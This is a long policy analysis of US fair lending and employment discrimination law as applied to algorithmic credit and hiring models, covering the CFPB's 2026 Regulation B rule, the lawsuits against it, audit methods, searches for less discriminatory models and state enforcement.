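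Federal credit regulators no longer ask lenders to justify disparities. The CFPB's new rule, which states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The agency adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgages, and state laws have not changed. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore predicts that the rule will mainly affect credit cards, car finance and personal loans.

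Courts may disagree with the agency. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act itself as covering disparate impact, regardless of the regulation. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

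### Checking a disparity against risk

If creditworthiness is the accepted reason for a gap, someone has to check whether the gap matches borrowers' actual risk. Outsiders can rarely do this because they see neither the lender's inputs nor the repayments. Coots and colleagues got both from a large US online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. Their main data covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and included every input to the platform's risk model and each borrower's monthly payments. The platform used BISG to estimate race and first names to estimate sex.

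Comparing default rates between groups can be a misleading test of whether a lender held them to the same standard. Suppose a lender predicts risk perfectly and approves everyone with less than a 10% chance of default. If most approved borrowers in one group have a 2% chance and most in another have an 8% chance, the groups' default rates will differ widely even though the lender applied the same cutoff to both.

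The researchers instead compared profits, an idea from the economist Gary Becker. A lender that prices risk correctly charges riskier borrowers just enough extra to cover their additional defaults, so it should earn about the same return on every group. Suppose a lender makes 100 one-year loans of $1,000 at 15% to each of two groups, and anyone who defaults pays nothing. If five people in the first group default, the lender collects $109,250 on $100,000, a return of 9.25%. If six people in the second group default, it collects $108,100, a return of 8.1%. The lender has undercharged the second group for its risk or overcharged the first.

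| Borrowers | Annual return on their loans |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

The platform priced loans relatively favourably for Black borrowers and for men, and relatively unfavourably for women. Coots and colleagues checked two innocent explanations. The first was risk, since the platform deliberately sought higher returns on riskier loans and would therefore earn less from safer groups. But Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, and the platform's target returns for them were among the highest. The second was that Black borrowers and men shopped around more and accepted only good offers. The researchers used another set of 125,345 applications to estimate what would have happened if everyone had taken the first loan they were approved for, and found the same gaps.

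The most likely cause was the risk model. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs, leaving out race and sex. It underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's interest rates fit this explanation, since among people charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

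Women paid more than their risk warranted, so creditworthiness could not justify the excess. Black borrowers paid less than their risk warranted. Adding race and sex to the model corrected both errors, but in the researchers' simulation it cut approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Approvals of women rose by 1.5 points. Fair lending law forbids models that use race or sex in this way.

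The profit test covers only people who got loans, so a lender that rejected Black applicants at random and priced the remaining loans correctly would pass it. The audit also relied on estimated race, which probably shrank the measured gaps, and it covered only one platform. Coots and colleagues expect similar results elsewhere because other researchers have found the same kinds of error in credit scores. The test needs only payment records and borrowers' estimated groups, so a regulator could run it on many lenders without seeing their models.

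### Why equally accurate models differ

The audit's two models performed almost equally well overall. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repays above a randomly chosen one who defaults. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model without race and sex scored 0.665 and the model with them scored 0.667, a difference well within the margin of error. But switching between them changed the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points.

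Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Many different models can make equally few mistakes about a population while making them about different people. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for loans, and 60 of the white applicants and 50 of the Black applicants would repay. (The numbers are invented.) A lender could end up with either of these models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
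| White applicants approved | 60 | 53 |
| Black applicants approved | 40 | 47 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 81 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 152 of 200 | 152 of 200 |
| White applicants who would repay and get a loan | 48 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| Black applicants who would repay and get a loan | 33 of 50 | 37 of 50 |

The lender makes the same number of good loans with either model, and the same number of bad ones, but only model B would pass the four-fifths rule. Which model a lender gets may depend on the random numbers used to start training, which past loans happened to be in the data, or settings that nobody thought much about. Some white applicants would be worse off under model B, which approves seven fewer of them.

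The last two rows of the table show what Caro and colleagues call differential validity, which means that a model identifies creditworthy people better in one group than in another. Model A approves 80% of the white applicants who would repay but 66% of the Black applicants who would. Caro and colleagues want regulators to check for this gap as well as for gaps in approval rates and prices. They point out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act aims to make credit equally available to "credit-worthy" customers, and that the CFPB once required Upstart, an online lender, to test its model's accuracy for each group.

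Their best argument is that a lender with model A could cheat by equalising the two approval rates, approving another 20 Black applicants at random from those the model rejected. Only about six of the 20 would repay. The lender would pass the usual test, but about 14 more people would have defaults on their records.

Validity is harder to measure than approval rates because a lender, like an employer, never learns how the people it rejected would have done. A model can also underestimate a group's average risk, as the audit found for Black borrowers, and still be poor at telling which members of the group are safe. Checking validity would therefore add information to the ordinary test but could hardly replace it.

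### Ways of searching

Most of the practitioners whom Black and colleagues interviewed search for a fairer model by dropping one input at a time. The lender removes an input, retrains the model, records its accuracy and disparity, puts the input back and removes the next. A model with 100 inputs yields 100 alternatives. This takes little compute, and it works if one input causes most of the disparity. But if commuting distance and ZIP code carry much the same information, the model can still use that information when either one is removed, and the lender never tries removing both. A former regulator said this kind of change "tends to be as far as companies go". Another interviewee called it an old-school method that no longer works, and most of the practitioners thought complex models needed something newer.

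A few lenders train thousands of candidate models and pick the one with the smallest disparity among those whose performance is within 1 to 2% of the best. The candidates can differ in their inputs, their settings or the sample of past loans they learned from. The lender uses race data to compare the models but not to train them. One engineer's firm set a budget, trained as many alternatives as it allowed, and treated the result as proof that the firm could not reasonably have done better.

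The most direct method is to build the goal into the training. Software normally adjusts a model to make its prediction errors as small as possible. A developer can have it minimise a sum instead:

prediction error + w × gap between the groups' scores

The weight w sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. If w is 0, the result is the ordinary model. A developer can also train a second model, called an adversary, to predict each applicant's race from the first model's score. The first model then learns to predict repayment while keeping its score as uninformative about race as possible. One interviewee whose firm had used adversarial networks found them far more effective than dropping inputs.

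In a related method, distribution matching, the developer trains the model to produce a similar distribution of scores for each group. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organisation, tried this on mortgage models. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), most of whom work there, report in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the method cut racial disparities in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, with no loss of accuracy.

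These methods take time and skill that a small lender may lack. Samad and colleagues propose a less demanding first step, which they call a horizontal search. Before tuning any one model, the lender trains several kinds, such as a simple formula and a collection of decision trees, and compares them. The lender first decides which measures matter to it, such as how many people get loans and how much the model hurts minority applicants. It then plots each model against those measures and weighs the trade-offs to choose one. The method comes from a 2021 paper by Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Luciano Floridi that used mortgage data from 2011, and Samad and colleagues repeated it on data from 2021. Those public records show whether a lender approved each application but not whether the borrower repaid. A model trained on them could be accurate and still copy lenders' past mistakes, so a lender should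 run the comparison on its own repayment data.

Every method gets harder as the number of groups grows. One engineer described having to watch a "2 by 7 matrix" of groups, where a change that helps one can hurt another.

### How much accuracy to give up

Suppose a lender's baseline model has an AUC of 0.740 and an adverse impact ratio of 0.70, and the lender finds an alternative with an AUC of 0.735 and a ratio of 0.82. If the lender approves 60% of white applicants with either model, the alternative raises the approval rate for Black applicants from 42% to about 49%, or 72 more loans for every 1,000 Black applicants. But out of every 1,000 pairs of a borrower who repays and one who defaults, the alternative ranks five more in the wrong order.

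Whether the lender adopts it depends on a rule that the lender writes for itself:

| Rule | Lowest acceptable AUC | Result for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 0.740 | Rejected |
| Loss of up to 1% of the AUC | 0.7326 | Accepted |
| Loss of up to 1% of the model's advantage over guessing | 0.7376 | Rejected |

The last two rules both sound like a 1% tolerance, but they differ because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The baseline's advantage over guessing is therefore only 0.240, and the alternative loses about 2% of it. A lender that reports a 1% tolerance to an examiner thus tells the examiner little. Black and colleagues found that lenders disagreed even on what to measure. Some used AUC, and others used simple accuracy, a forecast in dollars or the KS statistic, which is the largest difference, at any cutoff, between the shares of good and bad borrowers that a model would approve.

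Many firms tolerated almost no loss of predictive performance. A former regulator described several as "0 change" companies, which defended the policy by pointing to profit. A vendor had seen modellers refuse to replace a model with a KS of 0.50 with one that scored 0.49. Another interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. The fintech audit tested on about 79,000 loans, and its AUC estimates were still uncertain by more than 0.003 in each direction. Comparing two models on the same loans is more precise, but not nearly precise enough to detect a difference of 0.000001.

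The business side of the firm usually decides how much performance loss is acceptable, and whether to launch a model with a known disparity. Staff responsible for the model's financial soundness want to keep all of its performance, the fair lending staff argue for accepting some loss, and they negotiate each case. One interviewee called the question "the source of half of my misery in life". Several wished regulators would set a numerical limit.

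Lenders have a case for rejecting a fairer model that earns less. Small losses add up over millions of loans, and one lawyer saw no expectation that a bank should make unprofitable decisions. The old commentary to Regulation B also excused a practice if its purpose "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means, and a lender could read "as well" to mean without any loss.

But two interviewees noticed that the same lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or even 5% as the economy changes before retraining it. It is odd to reject a 0.7% loss that would help Black applicants while tolerating a loss several times larger that comes from neglect. A lender can reply that the losses add together, so a model that starts slightly worse will need retraining sooner. That is a real cost, but the lender can estimate it and include the figure in the memo, which would be a better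 justification than "0 change". A threshold set by regulators would end some of the bargaining, but lenders would probably stop searching as soon as they reached it.

### What counts as an alternative, and how hard it is to find

A lender that doesn't search for a fairer model may face a plaintiff who has searched for one. Traditionally the plaintiff had to find the alternative, but by 2023 CFPB officials were telling lenders to search for one themselves. Caro and colleagues note that there is very little guidance on this step and that credit cases have rarely reached it.

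Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tried to define what the plaintiff would have to show. The natural definition is a model that is at least as accurate as the lender's on the lender's test data and has a smaller gap in approval rates among the people who applied later. They proved that this definition is too easy to satisfy. A plaintiff who has both sets of records can write a rule that approves everyone in the test data who repaid, rejects everyone in it who didn't, and approves every later applicant. This rule is perfectly accurate on the test data and has no gap among the later applicants, but it is useless for deciding on anyone who applies after them.

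No sensible court would accept that rule, but Laufer and colleagues point out that no clear line separates it from an ordinary complex model that has partly memorised its data. Developers guard against memorising by testing on records kept out of training. A court can't do this, because the plaintiff has already seen all the records. Laufer and colleagues therefore count an alternative if someone could reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate on future applicants as the original, with a significantly smaller gap. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends partly on how complicated the alternative is. If a lender used a simple formula because it had little data, a plaintiff's huge neural network that beats it on the old records gives little reason to expect better results on new applicants.

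The same problem affects Samad's horizontal search. A lender can fairly compare different kinds of model on records it has held back, but a plaintiff who proposes a different kind in court will find it hard to show that the comparison is fair.

Under this definition, the alternative with an AUC of 0.735 would count only if the 0.005 difference was too small to expect among future applicants. The definition sets the minimum that the lender has to adopt. A lender can still choose a wider tolerance as a matter of policy.

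Laufer and colleagues also ask which data a court should use. Suppose a lender tests two models, finds them equal in accuracy and disparity, and picks one at random. A year later, the applicants' records show that the other model would have had a smaller disparity. To decide whether the lender did something wrong, the court should judge by what the lender could have known before release. If the question is which model the lender should use from now on, the court should use all the data, including the later records.

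#### Two excuses that mostly fail

A lender might argue that a smaller gap necessarily costs accuracy. That is true of a perfect model, which would approve exactly the 60 white and 50 Black applicants who would repay. Laufer and colleagues calculated how accurate a model has to be before this limit matters. They score a model by the share of good borrowers it approves minus λ times the share of bad borrowers it approves, where λ is the relative cost of approving a bad borrower. A model with no gap can match the original unless the original's score is above

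1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower repayment rates, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and wouldn't repay, and b₁ and b₂ are the two repayment rates. With 100 people in each group, 110 who would repay, 90 who wouldn't, and λ set to 1, the limit is 1 − (100/110) × 0.10, or about 0.91. Model A approves 81 of the 110 people who would repay and 19 of the 90 who wouldn't, so its score is about 0.53. When λ is 1, a model's KS is the highest such score it can reach, so the lender's minimum KS of 0.50 was about as far below the limit.

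The formula assumes that someone already knows who would repay, so it can't guarantee that a lender could build a fairer model from the inputs it has. But it does mean that a lender can't defend its gap by saying that accuracy and equality always conflict.

A lender might also argue that the search is too hard. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They also proved that, for a lender with full information about its applicants, a fast method can get as close to the best answer as anyone likes. If courts require an alternative to be noticeably better, a lender that has done a decent search faces little legal risk.

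They then tried a crude search on two public data sets. For each kind of model, they trained 10,000 versions that differed only in their random starting point or their sample of the training data. They drew up to 100 at a time, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of held-back records, and checked it on another. On census data, used to predict who earned over $50,000, the chosen decision tree had a gap 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average candidate's. The chosen logistic regression, a simple formula, had a gap 1.7 points smaller but was less accurate. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, improved by only 0.6 to 1 point but also became slightly more accurate. On a much smaller set of German credit records, which had little disparity to begin with, the search produced no reliable improvement.

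The gains are modest, as one might expect from a method that relies mostly on chance differences between models. The chosen model was also often not the fairest of those considered when tested on new data. For random forests on the census data, the search picked the best candidate only 30 to 37% of the time. So if a plaintiff finds in a lender's files a rejected model that later proved fairer, the lender has not necessarily done anything wrong. Laufer and colleagues rightly warn against penalising firms for this, because the safest response to such a penalty would be to test fewer models.

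### Is using race data in the search disparate treatment?

Every search for a fairer model uses race data at some stage. Even a lender that drops one input at a time needs each version's approval rates by race to decide which to keep. Lawyers disagree about how directly the data may be used in building the model.

It is settled that a lender can't use race as an input or set different cutoffs for different races, and lenders routinely measure a finished model's disparity. The dispute is about the methods in between, which are choosing among many candidate models by their disparity and adding a fairness term or an adversary to the training.

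Lawyers who call these methods disparate treatment argue that a lender that picks model B over model A because B approves more Black applicants has chosen for a racial reason, and that seven white applicants lose loans model A would have given them. New Haven lost its case over the firefighters' exam for much the same reason. Caro and colleagues think that the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions may further narrow what lenders and employers can do. A model trained with a heavy fairness term may also learn to reward details that have nothing to do with repayment but are common among Black applicants, and so use race without being given it.

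The reply is that the finished model treats any two people with the same record alike, whatever their race. The seven white applicants had no right to model A, which the lender might never have found if training had started from different random numbers. New Haven's firefighters had already studied for their exam and passed it, whereas a lender picks a model before anyone applies. In the firefighters' case, the Court also said that an employer may consider fairness to all races while designing a test. The third step of the legal test also requires comparing results by race. The Office of Legal Counsel would answer that this comparison is the flaw in the third step.

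Choosing the model with the smaller disparity is easiest to defend as lawful when the models predict equally well, because the disparity then only breaks a tie. The defense is weaker for the alternative with an AUC of 0.735, because the lender accepts slightly worse predictions partly to change the racial result. The loss of accuracy a lender will tolerate is therefore a legal choice as well as a commercial one. A lender that tolerates a larger loss to reduce the risk of a disparate impact claim increases the risk of a disparate treatment claim.

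Many lenders avoid the question by keeping race data out of model building. A vendor said regulators had never fully approved the newer methods, and Black and colleagues think this caution keeps lenders using worse tools. At one engineer's firm, the lawyers accepted a search for fairer models that used race data only to score candidate models after training, because it kept the data at "arm's length" from the model.

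That arrangement seems the most defensible at present. A lender can make it safer by setting the minimum acceptable accuracy before anyone sees results by race, and by recording that every candidate model above that minimum was good enough to use. The arrangement excludes adversarial training and fairness terms, which may reduce the gap further. Employers have more reason than lenders to accept this exclusion, since an applicant could argue that training a model to bring Black and white scores together amounts to adjusting test scores by race, which Title VII forbids.

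## What makes companies do the tests

A lender that tests its models and searches for fairer ones pays for staff and software, and sometimes gives up profit. Its customers will almost never find out whether it did this work. The pressure to do it can come from regulators, lawsuits, or inside the company.

US regulators police lenders mainly through supervision, which is routine inspection that doesn't require a complaint or suspicion. Examiners visit a bank, ask for its policies, test results and justification memos, and look for evidence of discrimination. If they find weaknesses, they tell the bank to fix them, and a bank that doesn't may face a formal enforcement case.

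Employment law depends on complaints, so someone has to suspect discrimination first. A worker or applicant who does files a charge with the EEOC, which investigates and then either sues the employer or gives the person permission to sue. In 2023 the EEOC settled a case against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, for $365,000. According to the EEOC, the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had noticed by submitting the same application with two different birth dates and getting an interview only with the later date. This test worked because the software had an explicit age rule. Changing only an applicant's race would not reveal disparate impact in the commuting model, which treats a Black and a white applicant with the same commute alike.

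Winning a disparate impact case also pays fairly little. Title VII allows punitive damages and compensation for distress only when discrimination is intentional, so a successful plaintiff usually gets back pay and a court order. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) caps punitive damages at $10,000 for an individual and, for a class action, at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less.

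A company may also test because its staff care about discrimination or because it worries about its reputation. It can stop at any time, and its lawyers may prefer that it not test at all. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk. If a company measures a gap and keeps the model anyway, it has created evidence that a plaintiff can use.

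| | Routine supervision | Complaints and lawsuits | Voluntary commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The regulator | Someone who suspects harm | The company |
| What a company risks by not testing | A bad examination, then an enforcement case | A lawsuit, if anyone notices the harm | Embarrassment |
| Who sees the results | Examiners, in confidence | The plaintiff, and perhaps the public | Whomever the company chooses |
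| Who can end the pressure | The head of the agency | Congress or the courts | The company |

### What lenders said about their motives

Black and colleagues' interviews with lenders' staff, vendors and former regulators are the best evidence on which pressure matters most. Interviewees said regulators' examinations drove the work more than private lawsuits did. One bank lawyer said, "we spend more of our time worrying about [the] regulators". The bank searched for alternatives and documented the searches because regulators expected it to. The lawyer thought the motive was more to avoid an unpleasant examination than litigation, and without the legal risk the bank wouldn't do the review at all.

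A vendor said that companies test their algorithms because they are afraid of regulation, and that nobody does it out of kindness. Another interviewee, who had seen no regular bias testing in insurance, thought insurers would start only if someone required it.

Enforcement cases helped indirectly. One lawyer described a fair lending team that used each new settlement to argue inside the company for higher standards. The lawyer also appealed to colleagues' consciences by asking whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing.

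The interviewees deal with examiners regularly and with plaintiffs rarely, so they may overrate examinations. On the other hand, people tend to describe their employers' motives generously, and these interviewees did not, which makes their accounts somewhat more credible. The interviews can't separate the effect of supervision from that of the liability behind it, because an examiner who finds a disparity has some leverage from the possibility that it is illegal. They are evidence that inspections made lenders take the law seriously, but not that inspections would work without it.

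Regulators told lenders to test and to look for alternatives but mostly didn't say how, and firms used that freedom in opposite ways. Some experimented without instructions, including the firm that trained as many alternative models as its budget allowed and the one that found adversarial networks so effective. Black and colleagues suggest that an official list of approved methods might have prevented both experiments.

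Other firms took the same silence as permission to do very little. The bank that often skips statistical tests on ordinary credit data said this was partly because expectations were unclear. Elsewhere the work was mostly defensive paperwork, and one engineer said that needing to show "we're trying here" is very different from wanting a search that finds better models.

It isn't clear from the interviews why each firm chose as it did, though a firm that already wanted to improve its models would find the freedom more useful. Clear guidance has drawbacks too. After the CFPB published its method for estimating race, lenders had little reason to ask applicants directly. Examiners could avoid some of these drawbacks by leaving the method open and asking every lender for the same facts, such as how many alternatives it tried and the gap and accuracy of each.

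### How supervision can end with an election

In April 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, told its staff in a memo that it would no longer conduct bias reviews or bring cases "based solely on statistical evidence". A disparate impact finding begins with statistics, so the memo effectively ended those reviews. The agency didn't have to publish a proposal, take comments or persuade a judge. In July the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact.

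On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it and to review their pending cases and existing court settlements. It also directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose the same liability. Although an executive order can't repeal a statute, it can stop federal agencies from enforcing it.

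Changing the credit regulation took longer. The CFPB proposed the change in November 2025, published it on 22 April 2026 and put it into force on 21 July. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), from the National Consumer Law Center, a legal group that works for low-income consumers, describes the rule as part of the government-wide effort that the order set out. The CFPB deleted a passage, first published in 1977, stating that Congress intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs*. Under the new text, a lender that uses a neutral-looking input breaks the rule only if it designed or applied that input as a proxy, intending to help or harm a protected group.

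Lenders still have a reason under federal law to review their models' inputs, because the review guards against deliberate proxies for protected traits. Except for mortgages, they no longer have a federal reason to compare approval rates or search for a fairer model.

The CFPB also narrowed a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains that the ban now covers words and images but not business decisions such as where to open branches or advertise. The agency acknowledged that some groups might be left out of advertising campaigns. This matters for algorithms because software that chooses who sees a credit card offer acts before anyone has applied, so a test of approval rates leaves out the people who never saw the offer.

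There is already some evidence that companies spend less on testing when the pressure drops. Two firms that test lenders' models, BLDS and SolasAI, have joined the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, a California group that works for access to credit, in a lawsuit against the rule. In National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), both firms report that clients have cut spending on their services. SolasAI adds that some prospective clients paused contract talks in anticipation of the rule, and that it had to delay raising capital. The firms gave no figures, and they had reason to emphasise their losses because they must show that the rule harmed them before a court will hear their case. Still, the interviewed practitioners would have predicted these cuts.

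Some lenders may now think testing is riskier than not testing. The plaintiffs interpret comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce as a warning that lenders will stop looking for disparities because the CFPB might treat any attempt to reduce them as disparate treatment.

### The argument over disparate impact liability

The administration first argues that ECOA's text does not mention effects, since it forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The plaintiffs answer that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs*. This reply is weak because the phrase there was the Court's summary, not the text of Title VII. Title VII also covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Court relied on such wording when it allowed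 disparate impact claims under each law, and ECOA has no similar wording.

The plaintiffs have a better argument from history. When Congress expanded the Act in 1976, the Senate's report cited *Griggs*. The Federal Reserve, which then wrote the credit rules, adopted the effects test a few months later, and it remained for almost 50 years. In 1995 and 1997 Congress considered but did not pass bills that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. In *Loper Bright*, the 2024 case that ended judges' duty to defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, the Supreme Court still gave special weight to interpretations that date from around a law's passage and stay consistent. This favours the 1977 reading over the 2026 one.

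The administration's second argument is that disparate impact liability raises constitutional problems. The CFPB shares the Office of Legal Counsel's worry that fear of liability pushes companies to balance their results by race. Trump's order went further, declaring that disparate impact liability "violates our Constitution". The plaintiffs reply that the CFPB gave no example of racial balancing from five decades of enforcement. They also cite the Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision, which held that limits built into disparate impact law avoid serious constitutional problems.

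Some lenders changed how they count untaxed income. A borrower living on untaxed benefits keeps more of each dollar than someone on a salary, so a lender that treats the two alike underestimates how much the borrower on benefits can repay. Correcting this helps everyone with untaxed income, whatever their race. Another change concerned how lenders treat applicants with criminal records.

The interviews are also evidence against the CFPB's worry, at least for lenders. Many banks don't even show their model builders the test results, and no interviewee described a bank that set racial targets. But the plaintiffs overstate their case when they claim that removing a barrier to credit benefits all borrowers and disadvantages nobody. In the earlier lending example, seven white applicants lose their loans when the lender chooses model B over model A, and a defence of disparate impact law has to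 account for them.

The CFPB's third argument is that the threat of liability may discourage lenders from adopting neutral policies that would expand credit. The plaintiffs note that the agency identified no such policy. A trade group whose members include Block, Chime and Upstart told the agency that disparate impact law provides a "pro-innovation framework", though these are the sort of companies the threat would be most likely to discourage.

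In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general gave a different reply to the Office of Legal Counsel, which would keep liability only where the facts suggest intent. They argued in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that looking at effects can expose well-disguised intentional discrimination. This answers the Office's position because the facts that suggest intent often come out only after someone has measured the effects.

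#### Where the lawsuits stand

The National Fair Housing Alliance and other plaintiffs sued on 27 May 2026 in the federal court in Washington. They didn't ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, so lenders are operating under it. Both sides want a decision without a trial. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs' main brief was due on 29 September and the CFPB's on 10 November, and the final brief is due on 12 January 2027.

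The plaintiffs also attack how the CFPB made the rule. They object that it allowed only 32 days for comments, over Thanksgiving, and convened no panel of small businesses. They also argue that Russell Vought has no lawful authority to run the agency. If they win only on points like these, the CFPB could fix the procedure and issue the same rule again. Only a ruling on what the Act means would settle the matter. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal, probably as far as the Supreme Court, and thinks the Court's conservative majority may well side with the agency. The Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate impact claims.

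### The retreat in employment and housing

In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close the disparate impact charges they were investigating and give the people who filed them permission to sue. Neither this nor its move to drop the four-fifths rule changes employers' liability for disparate impact under Title VII.

But closing the charges takes away an investigation that workers can't easily replace. The EEOC can demand an employer's selection rates at no cost to the person who complained. Someone with only permission to sue has to find a lawyer willing to take a case in which the employer holds the evidence and the law limits the award.

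Early in 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) also proposed to eliminate its disparate impact regulation, which sets out what each side has to prove. The National Consumer Law Center warned in *Comments To HUD on DI Proposal* (2026) that this would significantly weaken HUD's enforcement of the Fair Housing Act. Tenants and borrowers could still sue over disparate impact, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing such suits rests on the Act itself, but courts would have to work out more of the procedure themselves.

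### What still pushes companies to test

The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises lenders to keep monitoring for disparate impact despite the CFPB's rule, partly because borrowers still have five years to sue under ECOA and can argue that the agency misread the law. A lender that stops testing a credit card model in 2026 could be defending it in 2031, under a different administration and perhaps after a court has struck down the rule.

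ECOA weakens that threat by also protecting a lender that acts in good faith in conformity with an official rule, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. Lenders will surely invoke this protection, but whether it covers them is debatable, since the new rule doesn't tell anyone to stop testing, and a lender that ignores a large gap isn't obviously conforming to any rule. A cautious lawyer would probably advise a lender to keep the tests, though an executive who wants to cut costs could cite the protection as a reason to drop them.

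#### Mobley v. Workday

The most important private lawsuit concerns hiring. When Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, the company argued that it only supplied software and that the employers made the decisions. In April 2024, the EEOC, then under the Biden administration, filed a brief supporting Mobley. The court ruled later that year that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. Had it accepted Workday's argument, a developer whose tool screens applicants for thousands of employers would have had little legal reason to test it.

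In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's tools had screened out since September 2020. The group could be enormous, because Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether the software discriminates. But awards that are usually small could add up across so many claims, and that possibility gives other developers a reason to check their tools even when no examiner makes them do it.

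Age discrimination claims, the kind that grew, are the least suited to making developers look for fairer models. Under the federal age discrimination law, an employer can defend a disparate impact by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The Supreme Court held in 2005 that this defense doesn't depend on whether the employer had a less discriminatory way to reach its goal. So a developer worried mainly about age claims has reason to measure its model's disparate impact and prepare an explanation, but less reason to search for an alternative.

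#### State enforcement

The 14 attorneys general who issued the September 2026 guidance include those of California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, but not Colorado, which repealed its assessment duty in May. They wrote that the president and federal agencies can't rewrite statutes by order or memo, and that disparate impact claims remain available under state and federal law. They also recommended that companies collect data to check that their practices are fair. The guidance creates no new duties, and an attorney general's office generally acts on complaints or investigations, not routine visits.

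New York's financial regulator is in a stronger position because it examines the companies it licenses. On the day the CFPB published its rule, the regulator sent them a letter reminding them that credit decisions with a disparate impact "may constitute an unlawful discriminatory practice" under state law, so lenders in New York can still expect questions from examiners. Illinois has its own credit discrimination law, and since January 2026 it has also barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups.

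In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used AI models to decide on applications. Campbell alleged that Earnest had failed to test the models for disparate impact. One input was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which Campbell said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The company had also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

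In the settlement, Earnest agreed to set up written controls over its models, test them and report to the attorney general. This recreates much of what bank examiners used to do, but only for one company. The settlement also gives other lenders in the state a concrete reason to test, because the state's accusations against Earnest included failing to test. However, a settlement sets no precedent, and a state can pursue only a few companies at a time.

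#### Unfair-practices law as a substitute

Campbell relied partly on Massachusetts's consumer protection law, which bans unfair practices in general. Federal law has a similar ban, usually shortened to UDAP, for unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, examine whether it could take over some of the work of disparate impact law in lending. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

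- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers
- consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury
- the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it

None of these conditions refers to race, any other protected characteristic, or a less discriminatory alternative. Gillis and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should not equate unfairness with disparate impact. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects 3,000 people a year, most of them Black, costing each of them $500, and saves other customers $2 million in interest. The $1.5 million injury is smaller than the benefit, so the practice is probably not unfair. But if another model would save customers just as much while wrongly rejecting only 2,000 people, with a smaller racial gap, the lender could lose at the third step of the disparate impact test.

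Now suppose the savings are only $1 million and no fairer model exists. The lender would have a good defence to a disparate impact claim, but the practice might be unfair. Real cases would be much harder to calculate. Gillis and colleagues point out that regulators have never settled what counts as a substantial injury from an algorithm, or when a rejected applicant could reasonably have avoided it by going to another lender.

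Federal agencies have a short record of treating discrimination as an unfair practice. The Federal Trade Commission first used the unfairness ban this way in its case against Passport, a group of car dealerships that it accused of charging Black and Latino customers more. One commissioner dissented, arguing that the FTC Act is not an anti-discrimination law. In 2022, the CFPB tried to write the same theory into its examination manual. A federal court struck down the change in 2023, and the agency abandoned its appeal in 2025.

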